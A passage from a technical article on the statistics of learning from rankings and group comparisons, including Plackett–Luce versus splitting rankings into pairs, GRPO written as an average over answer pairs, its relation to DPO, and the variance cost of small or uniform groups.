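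$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

Saha and Gopalan proved that if the judge names only the winner, no algorithm can improve on this order, whether the set size $k$ is 2 or 200. With eight items in each round instead of two, every item can take part four times as often. But if the items are evenly matched, each wins one in eight of its rounds instead of one in two, so its expected number of wins stays the same. This is consistent with the Fisher calculation, in which a winner never gives more information than two pairs when the answers are equally good.

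If the judge instead ranks the top $m$ items, the necessary number of rounds falls by a factor of about $m$, and Saha and Gopalan gave algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors. The proofs depend on how easily two rival hypotheses about the scores can be distinguished from the feedback. According to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), the KL divergence between the outcomes predicted by the two hypotheses grows by a factor of $m$ when the judge ranks the top $m$.

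The same pattern holds for the harder task of sorting all $n$ items. In Saha and Gopalan's *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), seeing only the winner of each set takes as many rounds as comparing pairs, up to a constant factor, while seeing a ranking of the top $m$ items divides the number of rounds by about $m$. One of the paper's algorithms includes the same reference item in every set, so that it can compare items that never appear together.

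These theorems measure the number of rounds of judging, for items that already exist. A language model that writes fresh answers for each round must generate four times as many for a set of eight as for a pair. Asking only for the winner of eight is then inefficient, because the number of rounds stays of the same order. A full ranking of eight reduces the number of rounds by about as much as it increases the number of answers per round, so the gain, measured in generations, is only a constant factor.

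### Splitting a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs, a method statisticians call rank breaking. It treats the 28 results from a single ranking of eight answers as if they came from 28 separate comparisons.

Rank breaking still leads to the right scores if the Plackett–Luce model describes how a judge ranks the answers. Under that model, the order of any two of eight answers follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, whatever the other six are, so each pair is valid evidence by itself. The only error is treating the pairs as independent, which affects the precision of the estimate but not the value it approaches.

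Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two ways of using a ranking in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. They proved that both the Plackett–Luce estimate and the split estimate converge to the true weights. With enough data, the Plackett–Luce estimate is more precise because it uses the true probabilities of the rankings. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, its error was smaller than the split estimate's as the data grew, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

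Their guarantees for limited data appear to show the opposite. The error bound for the Plackett–Luce estimate grows with $K^2$, while the one for split pairs has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to a loose proof rather than a weakness of the method.

The loss from splitting is small for rankings of practical length. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, derived the large-sample variance of both estimates. For equally good answers, their formulas give the following information per ranked answer:

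$$\text{full ranking: }1-\frac{H_K}{K}\qquad\qquad\text{split into pairs: }\frac{3(K-1)}{4(K+1)}$$

For eight answers, these are 0.66 and 0.58. Splitting therefore keeps 88% of the information, and the ranking is worth 9.3 independent pairs instead of 10.6. The share kept is 94% for rankings of four and approaches 75% as rankings get very long. In Han and Xu's simulations, the split estimate likewise had only a slightly larger standard deviation.

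The two methods weight the places in the ranking differently. When all eight scores start out equal, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the top answer up with weight 0.88 and the bottom one down with weight 1.72, because the bottom answer was passed over in all seven choices. Splitting the ranking into pairs pushes the top and bottom answers equally hard in opposite directions, with the pushes on the other six spaced evenly between them.

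A developer who splits rankings into pairs can easily overestimate the amount of data, because 28 pairs from one ranking carry only as much information as 9.3 separate pairs. This may help explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs.

Computing error bars takes much less computation when rankings are split into pairs. For a ranking of eight answers, Han and Xu's exact variance formula sums over 40,320 orders, 720 times as many terms as the formula for split pairs. Training doesn't need this sum because the Plackett–Luce loss for eight answers has only seven terms.

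A better estimate of the scores doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible actions in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward leaves an expected loss of at least 0.1, however much data there is. This happens because an action that seldom appears in the comparisons can get a high score by chance. Choosing by a cautious lower estimate of each reward fixes this in their example, and they see the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical substitute.

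### Does a longer ranking always help?

Like the error bound of Zhu and colleagues, two others listed in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) grow with the length of the ranking, both with $K^3$. Taken literally, these bounds would mean that learning gets harder when a judge ranks more answers, although a longer ranking contains every shorter ranking of its answers.

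Lee and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this kind of learning that improves with length. In their setting, the reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ features. An algorithm called M-AUPO receives a prompt, selects up to $K$ answers from a pool, and gets a ranking of them. It starts with the pair whose comparison would be most informative and adds answers as long as the average uncertainty in the set does not fall. After $T$ rankings of length $K$, the gap between the reward of the best answer and that of the algorithm's choice is at most of the order

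$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible after many rounds. To reach a given error, rankings of eight thus need a quarter as many rounds as pairs. But each round uses four times as many answers, so the total number of answers is the same. As in the Fisher calculation, the large gain is per label.

They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $d/(K\sqrt T)$. The two results differ by a factor of $\sqrt K$, so a better algorithm or proof might still show a larger benefit from long rankings.

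Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the same leading term. It also makes the negligible term smaller, because that term grows with $K^4$ under the Plackett–Luce loss but not with split pairs. In a simulation with five features and rankings of up to five answers, the final gap was 0.02 with splitting and 0.04 with the Plackett–Luce loss. This doesn't show that splitting learns more from the same rankings, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues. The two versions of M-AUPO also chose which answers to rank in different ways. The Plackett–Luce version had to approximate an average over possible rankings to choose them, and Lee and colleagues blame this approximation for its worse result.

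Longer rankings also helped in tests with real text. Lee and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, one with 100 answers per prompt and the other with seven. A reward model ranked the answers, and the gap shrank as the rankings grew from two answers to seven. The datasets already contained these answers, but a developer who wanted to choose the most informative eight of 100 new answers would have to generate all 100.

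### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these results assume that the Plackett–Luce model describes the judge correctly. Under this model, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other answers are in the set. Near-copies break this rule, and a language model often produces them when it samples many answers to one prompt.

Suppose that A and B are equally good and that B′ is a copy of B. A judge who recognises the copy ranks A first half the time and last the other half, with B and B′ in random order. If the judge reports only winners, A wins half the time and B a quarter, so the estimated chance that A beats B is 67%. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the full rankings gives 44%. Splitting the rankings into pairs is less efficient in theory than fitting the full rankings, but here it gives the correct 50%.

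When preferences are near-certain, a small change in one can also greatly change the prediction for another pair. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 4.6, and a 99.9% chance to a lead of 6.9. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, A's predicted chance of beating C is 50%. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 91%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites work by Xu and Kankanhalli showing that Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce are both fragile in this way, but that Plackett–Luce is strictly more robust.

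Wu and colleagues deal with unreliable rankings by changing the loss. They allow for a probability $\rho$ that the true order is the one that fits the current scores worst. Finding that order would seem to require checking all 40,320 orders of eight answers, but they prove that it is simply the order from the lowest score to the highest. The loss becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal L_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed order})+\rho\,\mathcal L_{\text{PL}}(\text{lowest score first})$$

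The second term keeps the model from becoming overconfident. With two answers and $\rho=0.1$, for example, training stops widening the preferred answer's lead once the model gives it a 90% chance of winning. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the change did little harm when the rankings were clean and helped most when the ranking errors affected the top places. It also made larger groups of answers more reliable to train on when a reward model ranked them.

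Errors shared across a ranking are harder to correct. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the judge errs independently on each answer, but a real judge who misreads the prompt or likes long answers makes the same mistake throughout the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge's personal taste adds a tenth as much variance as the random error in one comparison. A ranking of eight answers from one judge is then worth fewer than six pairs from different judges, instead of 10.6, and even an endless ranking would be worth only 11 pairs. If one reward model judges everything, its biases affect both pairs and rankings, and collecting more pairs or longer rankings can't average them out.

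The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings are also more work for annotators than single comparisons. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at a time. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) links this difficulty to the limits of human memory and attention.

A judge who sorts eight answers by comparing two at a time may need 16 comparisons, because the order contains 15.3 bits and each comparison gives at most one. Sixteen comparisons by independent judges would be worth 16 pairs, while the ranking is worth 10.6. Ranking is faster if reading takes most of the time, since the judge reads eight answers instead of the roughly 21 in 10.6 separate pairs. If a reward model scores each answer, sorting the scores takes almost no computation.

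### A test with an automatic judge

Katkuri and colleagues tested whether rankings help when an AI model supplies them. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each of 182 rounds, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna made four judgements of camera images, and these judgements were used to train the robot's reward model. Each judgement either compared two images or ranked three, four or five. By the Fisher calculation, a ranking of three images should have been worth 2.3 pairs, a ranking of four 3.8 pairs, and a ranking of five 5.4 pairs.

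| Feedback | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Rankings did not consistently raise success rates, and neither way of using them was consistently better. No difference between Plackett–Luce and splitting was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only five runs per setting and standard errors of up to 22 points, a moderate advantage could easily have gone undetected. The drawer task also left little room for improvement, since an oracle baseline succeeded only 86% of the time. The same baseline reached 100%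 on the door task and 88% on the button task, so better feedback could have helped there.

The choice of images may explain part of the result. The program drew them at random from a large collection, so some were probably nearly identical. The instructions required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so the extra places in a ranking may have been mostly guesses.

In another test on the drawer task, the robot received one ranking of three images per round. Over five runs it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 89% when it received four pairs per round. The theory predicts a lower success rate, since 182 rankings of three are worth about 425 pairs and the four-pair condition used 728. But when Katkuri and colleagues chose images from different stages of the task instead of drawing them at random, the success rate in three matched runs rose from 27% to 93% with the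 same number of rankings.

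## Is a group update more than an average of pair updates?

A few lines of algebra turn the GRPO update into an average over all the pairs in the group, although the formula doesn't directly compare any two answers. This makes it possible to calculate what a group adds beyond separate pairs.

### From weights on answers to weights on pairs

Take one prompt with $G$ answers, and write $g_i$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. Leave out the division by the standard deviation for now, and use the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is then its average lead over the others:

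$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j)$$

Putting this into the update for the prompt gives

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,g_i=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j)\,g_i$$

Each pair appears twice in the double sum, once as $(r_i-r_j)g_i$ and once as $(r_j-r_i)g_j$. These two terms add up to $(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$. The group contains $\binom G2=G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so

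$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\binom G2}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

The update is therefore the average, over all pairs, of half the reward difference times the gradient difference. Zhou and colleagues prove this for GRPO without clipping or a distance penalty, and point out that it makes the update a U-statistic, the statistical term for an average of this kind over all pairs in a sample. The sample variance is another example, since it equals the average over all pairs of half the squared difference. In the same way, the GRPO update is the sample covariance between rewards and gradients. Because $g_i$ averages to zero over the model's own answers, the true covariance is exactly the gradient of the expected reward, so the update is unbiased at every group size, including two.

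With 0/1 rewards, a pair of answers with the same mark contributes nothing because its reward difference is zero. In the example with three correct answers among eight, 15 of the 28 pairs remain. Each contributes half the gradient of its correct answer minus half the gradient of its wrong one. Every correct answer is in five of these pairs, so its weight in the average over all 28 is 5 × ½ ÷ 28 = 5/56. Every wrong answer is in three, so its weight is −3/56. The advantages give the same weights. For example, a correct answer's reward exceeds the mean of the other seven by 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, and dividing by eight gives 5/56.

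For $k$ correct answers, let $\bar g_+$ be the mean gradient of the correct answers and $\bar g_-$ that of the wrong ones. Adding up the mixed pairs gives

$$\hat g=\frac{k(G-k)}{G(G-1)}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

The contrast $\bar g_+-\bar g_-$ sets the direction of the update, and the fraction in front, which is half the share of mixed pairs, sets its size. With three correct answers out of eight, the fraction is 15/56, or about 0.27.

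### The same pairs under DPO

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the DPO update for a single pair as a weight times the same difference of gradients. The weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the score lead, and it equals $\beta/2$ for every pair at the first update. Averaging over all 15 mixed pairs then gives $\frac\beta2(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$, which points in the same direction as the GRPO update for that prompt.

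The two methods differ from the start in how much each prompt counts:

| Correct answers among eight | Mixed pairs | GRPO without division by standard deviation | GRPO with division | DPO on all mixed pairs, first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.33 | $\beta/2$ |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.43 | $\beta/2$ |
| 3 or 5 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | $\beta/2$ |
| 4 | 16 | 0.29 | 0.50 | $\beta/2$ |

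The numbers are the weights on $\bar g_+-\bar g_-$. If the developer averages over each prompt's mixed pairs, DPO gives the same weight to every prompt with at least one mixed pair. GRPO gives more weight to prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time.

Later in training, the directions can also differ. Suppose one of the three correct answers, $y_1$, already scores 2 higher than the other seven answers, which all score the same. The five pairs that contain $y_1$ then have a DPO weight of $0.12\beta$, while the other ten still have $0.5\beta$, so $y_1$ gets only 11% of the total upward push instead of a third. GRPO still gives each correct answer a third, because its weights depend only on the rewards.

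How soon this difference matters depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 2 means that the log-probability of the correct answer, relative to that of the wrong one, is 20 higher than under the reference model. The ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of almost 500 million, but for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens this takes only a 2% rise in the probability of each token. With long answers, DPO's update for a pair can therefore become small after a small change in the model. GRPO's update for a prompt shrinks only when the verifier's marks on fresh answers become more uniform.

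*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the common direction to argue for DPO as a substitute for GRPO that takes less compute in agents that call tools. By their theorem, the two gradients consist of the same pairwise directions with different positive weights. The weighted sums can still differ, as the example with $y_1$ shows. Their method still samples a group of attempts for each task, scores them for correctness with small deductions for tool calls and length, and trains on the best and the worst. It therefore saves compute in training but not in generation.

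If rewards can also fall between 0 and 1, GRPO and DPO weight pairs differently even at the first update. GRPO without the division gives a pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 eight times the weight of a pair with 0.9 and 0.8. DPO gives both pairs a starting weight of $\beta/2$ because it uses only the order of the rewards. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) describes this as a difference in how the methods treat risk. In its derivation, GRPO is risk-neutral because it scores a policy by its average reward, while DPO is risk-seeking to a limited degree because it selects answers by whether they win.

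### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The standard version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the result for 0/1 rewards. If the baseline is the mean of the whole group, the weight on the contrast without the division is $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is exactly $\sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves

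$$\hat g=\sigma\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards multiplies every pair in the group by the same number, so it changes the balance between prompts but not the direction of the update for each prompt. A group with one correct answer among eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group without the division and 66% with it. This multiplier is the only thing the group update has that an average over pairs lacks, because it depends on all the answers together.

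For large groups, the division also changes what training maximises, from the pass rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An improvement of one percentage point therefore has a weight of 2.0 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so very easy prompts get extra weight as well as very hard ones.

Bay and Yearick estimate the size of this shift for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems whose pass rates come from 64 Llama-3.1-8B answers per problem. In the limit of large groups, the division raises the share of total weight on prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. For groups of eight, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because groups from such prompts often contain no mixed pair. The calculation assumes that the contrast between right and wrong answers has the same length for every prompt, which may not be true in a real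 model.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation does not affect the balance between prompts, because a mixed pair always has a standard deviation of ½. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at a pass rate of $p$, the average advantage of a correct answer is $1-p$ in a group of two and $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a very large group. At a pass rate of 10%, these are 0.9 and 3. A comparison between small and large groups under standard GRPO therefore also compares two slightly different objectives.

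Dividing by the standard deviation also means the update is no longer exactly unbiased. As *ViRA* (2026) explains, the standard deviation depends on every answer in the group, including the one whose advantage it rescales. Zhou and colleagues show that the standardised update approaches a U-statistic as the group grows, as long as the pass rate stays away from 0 and 1.

Finally, the division makes the steps larger. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving it out shrinks the advantages by a factor of almost 3 in groups of eight and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. These figures are for the extreme case, in which only one answer differs from the rest, while in an evenly split group the factor is 2 at any size. Removing the division without raising the learning rate therefore also slows training.

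This makes a simulation by Bay and Yearick harder to interpret. The simulation replaced the language model with 6,000 prompts that each had a single adjustable number. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the prompts that started in the hardest quarter averaged a pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The difference fits the theory that the division favours hard prompts, but larger steps could explain some of it.

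### GRPO as contrastive learning

*It Takes Two* classifies GRPO as contrastive learning, a family of methods whose gradient is a weighted average over good examples minus a weighted average over bad ones. DPO contrasts one good answer with one bad answer, and GRPO contrasts however many of each the group contains. The paper uses this contrast to question the usual explanation of why large groups help, which is that their mean reward accurately estimates the pass rate. A larger group makes the estimates of the two averages more precise but does not change the quantities being estimated.

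Two answers give a very poor estimate of the pass rate $p$, because the mean of two 0/1 rewards can only be 0, ½ or 1, but the errors average out over many pairs. A correct answer gets an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise. Its average advantage is therefore $1-p$, the same as if the pass rate were known exactly. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer gets $-p$ on average. The paper's training runs with two answers per prompt came close to the accuracy of runs with sixteen.

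To explain why the contrast reduces noise, *It Takes Two* treats the wrong answer's gradient as a control variate, a quantity that shares some of its random variation with the quantity of interest. Subtracting $c$ times such a quantity changes the variance to

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_+-c\,g_-)=\operatorname{Var}(g_+)+c^2\operatorname{Var}(g_-)-2c\operatorname{Cov}(g_+,g_-)$$

If the covariance is positive, this variance is no larger than $\operatorname{Var}(g_+)$ for any $c$ between 0 and $2\operatorname{Cov}(g_+,g_-)/\operatorname{Var}(g_-)$. It is smallest at half that upper limit, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(g_+)$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two gradients. A policy gradient without a baseline has $c=0$, and using the group mean as the baseline gives $c=1$ whatever the number of correct answers.

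The proposition is correct, but $c=1$ is not always a good choice. If the two gradients are equally variable, subtracting one from the other multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$. The variance falls to 40% of its original value if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8, but rises to 140% if it is 0.3. Wu, Ma and colleagues expect a substantial correlation because the same model writes both answers to the same prompt. For any given prompt, however, the sampling program draws the answers independently, so their gradients have no covariance. Any correlation can therefore come only from differences between prompts.

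The noise reduction within a prompt has another explanation, which needs no correlation. Because the gradients of all answers average to zero, $p\,\bar g_+$ and $-(1-p)\,\bar g_-$ both estimate the true gradient, one from the correct answers and one from the wrong answers. If single answers are equally noisy, the variances of the two estimates are in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, since a higher pass rate means more correct answers but also a larger factor in front. The most precise combination gives them weights of $1-p$ and $p$, and the result is

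$$(1-p)\cdot p\,\bar g_+ + p\cdot\big(-(1-p)\,\bar g_-\big)=p(1-p)(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

This combination is the GRPO contrast, correctly weighted. At a pass rate of 10%, the estimate from the few correct answers gets 90% of the weight. The view of GRPO as contrastive learning is therefore still valid, even though the control-variate argument does not explain the gain for a single prompt.

### The three sources of error

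The U-statistic form also makes it possible to split the error of an update into separate parts. Zhou and colleagues do this for a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ answers each, again without the division by the standard deviation. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the update from one batch and the true gradient, follows the formula

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

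The first term comes from the choice of prompts. Each prompt has its own true gradient, and $c_1$ measures how much these gradients vary around their average. Writing more answers to the same prompts cannot reduce this error, so the term does not contain $G$.

The constant $c_2$ measures how much the update from a single answer varies when the baseline is the true pass rate. The term containing $c_2$ depends only on the total number of generations, $BG$, so a batch of 64 generations has the same amount of this noise whether it consists of 32 pairs or eight groups of eight.

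The last term appears because estimating the baseline from the group adds error. For two answers $i$ and $j$, this error is $-\frac12\big[(r_i-p)\,g_j+(r_j-p)\,g_i\big]$, so the difference between each answer's reward and $p$ affects the weight of the other answer. These errors average to zero, are uncorrelated with the rest of the update, and shrink faster than the other noise as the group grows.

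The size of the last term follows from the error in the baseline itself. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the variance of the mean of the other answers as $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. At a pass rate of 50%, the typical error is 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with sixteen. This error multiplies the gradient of each answer, and averaging over the group divides the resulting variance by $G$. Compared with the noise that remains when the baseline is known, the added variance is therefore about

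$$\frac{1}{G-1}$$

The approximation assumes that right and wrong answers have gradients of similar length and that the true gradient is small compared with the noise. If the squared length of the true gradient were a tenth of the average squared length of one answer's contribution, the added variance at $G=8$ would be 17% instead of 14%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive a matching formula in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. With rewards of +1 and −1 and $n$ answers, they find a variance of $4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)/(n-1)$, where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the gradient's length. Because the formula divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, eight answers with an estimated baseline are as good as seven with a known one. They assume that an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the length of its gradient, and support this with a statistical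 test. Their derivation uses only the length of each gradient, not its direction, so it describes the noise in an update but not the signal.

Small groups estimate the pass rate more reliably than *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the group mean misses the true pass rate by more than 0.3. The bound exceeds 100% for groups of two and is still almost 50% for groups of eight. It is loose because it has to hold for every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. For 0/1 rewards at a pass rate of 50%, the actual chance with eight answers is only 7%.

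### How much more than pairs?

A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, but averaging over all of them reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.75 compared with averaging over four separate pairs. A single pair has twice the variance of two answers with a known baseline, so averaging over $G/2$ separate pairs leaves $2/G$ of one answer's noise, while averaging over all the pairs leaves $1/(G-1)$. The ratio between these is $2(G-1)/G$, which is always less than 2. The strong form of the argument for groups, that a group must teach far more because it contains so many pairs, is therefore wrong.

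| Answers to one prompt | Pairs in the group | Variance added by estimating the baseline | Variance with separate pairs, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 1.50 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 1.75 |
| 16 | 120 | 7% | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1.6% | 1.97 |

The extra pairs add so little because they reuse the same answers. If A and B are correct and C is wrong, the pairs A–C and B–C both contain C's random features. Using all the pairs is still worthwhile, since it takes no more generations, verdicts or gradients than using four separate pairs, but it can never cut the variance by more than half.

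The gain is larger when a developer would otherwise train on only one mixed pair from the group. With three correct answers and five wrong ones, the variance of $\bar g_+-\bar g_-$ is 1/3 + 1/5 = 0.53 times that of a single answer's gradient, compared with 2 times for one pair. Averaging all 15 mixed pairs therefore reduces the variance as much as averaging 3.75 independent pairs. If only one of the eight answers is correct, the seven mixed pairs are equivalent to only 1.75 independent ones, because they all share that correct answer.

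A comparison at the same number of generations also has to account for the choice of prompts. Suppose the variance between the true gradients of different prompts is 2% of one answer's noise. The errors below are for 64 generations, scaled so that the noise from all 64 answers under a known baseline is 1.

| Source of error | 32 prompts, 2 answers each | 8 prompts, 8 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | 0.04 | 0.16 |
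| Answers, with a known baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimating the baseline | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Total | 2.04 | 1.30 |

In this example, the pairs would need about 100 generations to reach the error that the groups of eight reach with 64. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than the sevenfold advantage one might expect from comparing 28 pairs with four. If the true gradients differed much more from prompt to prompt, the first row would account for most of the error, and the 32 pairs would have the smaller total.

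*It Takes Two* omits this drawback of pairs from its variance argument. According to one of its lemmas, the variance of a batch is inversely proportional to the number of answers in it, so a developer can halve the group size and double the number of prompts without increasing the variance. The lemma assumes that all answers contribute independently. But answers that serve as each other's baseline are dependent, and in groups of two this dependence doubles the noise within each prompt.

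*Le Critique* also distinguishes two benefits of a larger group. It improves the baseline, and it averages the gradients of more answers. The second benefit doesn't depend on comparing answers, so a method that gets its baseline from a separate value network, a model trained to predict the reward, benefits equally. Going from eight to sixteen answers per prompt halves the noise from the answers even with a perfect baseline. The better baseline accounts only for the fall in the added variance from 14% to 7%.

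For hard prompts and small groups, subtracting the group's baseline can add more noise than it removes. With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, the variance is proportional to $p/G$. With the mean of the other answers as baseline, it is proportional to $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. Under the same assumptions as before, the second is smaller only if $p$ is greater than $1/G$. The baseline therefore reduces the variance only when the pass rate is above 50% for a group of two, or above 12.5% for a group of eight.

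### Measured errors on a small model

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the error of real gradients. They wrote 500 arithmetic questions, such as two- or three-step additions and single multiplications, and marked each answer right or wrong. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in three setups: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained version with a few worked examples in the prompt. For groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers, they compared three baselines: zero, the mean score of the other answers, and the true pass rate.

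The update without a baseline had the largest error for every version and group size. Using the group mean as the baseline reduced the error considerably. With eight answers, the error was close to that from using the true pass rate, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable. This fits the predicted added variance of 14% at eight answers, 3% at 32 and 1.6% at 64. The error was also smaller for the more capable versions, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to their more predictable answers.

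The errors of all three updates fell as the groups grew. But the number of questions stayed at 500, so groups of 64 used sixteen times as many generations as groups of four. The measurement therefore confirms that eight answers are enough for a good baseline, but it doesn't show that larger groups are a better use of a fixed number of generations. It also leaves out groups of two, where the theory predicts the greatest disadvantage.

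Zhou and colleagues relate the size of these errors to the final result of training. For a constant learning rate, they prove an upper limit on the gap between the average reward and the best achievable. One part of the limit shrinks with every update. The other is a floor that, for small learning rates, is proportional to the learning rate times the mean squared error, so a developer who halved the mean squared error could double the learning rate without raising the floor. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero only where the reward is as high as possible, so that training cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Nobody has established that this assumption holds for language models.

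## How much of a batch is lost when all answers get the same reward?

A uniform group takes as many generations as any other group but contributes nothing to the update. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, all $G$ answers are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a uniform group is therefore

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
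|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.9 gives the same figures as 0.1.

DPO on a verifier's marks skips the same prompts, because they have no pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. At a pass rate of 10%, a developer who samples eight answers per prompt and trains on one such pair loses 43% of prompts, the same as with GRPO. Sampling only two answers loses 82%. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so almost every prompt yields a pair, though a tiny difference in score may mean little.

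If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward would be $2/(G+1)$, or 22% for groups of eight. These uniform groups are much more common in real training, because many prompts are almost always solved or almost never solved. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 74% of groups of eight were uniform under ordinary sampling. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first eight answers were all correct for 51% of prompts and all wrong for 15%. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct prompts kept rising as the model improved.

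### Why counting unused answers overstates the loss

Suppose a developer can generate 16 answers, each with a 10% chance of passing. If the answers are split into eight pairs, each pair has an 18% chance of being mixed, so on average 8 × 2 × 0.18 = 2.9 answers get a non-zero weight. A single group of 16 has an 81% chance of being mixed, so on average 16 × 0.81 = 13 answers get a non-zero weight. By this count, the single group uses 4.5 times as much of the batch.

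Most of those 13 answers get very little weight, however. If the baseline is the mean reward of the other answers, both answers in a mixed pair have a weight of 1, one positive and one negative. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer also gets +1, but each of the fifteen wrong ones gets only −0.07. With $k$ correct answers, the weights add up, ignoring their signs, to

$$\frac{2k(G-k)}{G-1}$$

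The average of this sum over all possible groups, including uniform ones, is $2Gp(1-p)$. For 16 answers at a pass rate of 10%, the average total is 2.9 whether they form eight pairs or one group. A larger group spreads the same average total weight over more answers.

The average update is therefore also the same, so the pairs lose only precision. As shown earlier, estimating the baseline adds $1/(G-1)$ to the variance, so the eight pairs have 1.9 times the variance of the group, not 4.5 times. The 1.9 already includes the effect of uniform groups, so adding their loss again would count it twice.

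Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises the average total weight of the group of 16 to 8.2 but leaves the average for the pairs at 2.9. The larger group then produces a bigger step in the same direction.

Answers that all get the same reward still contain some useful information. If the true pass rate were 10% and the training program used that figure, it would give each of eight wrong answers a weight of −0.1. The weights are zero only because the program estimates the pass rate from the same eight answers.

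### Resampling until every group is mixed

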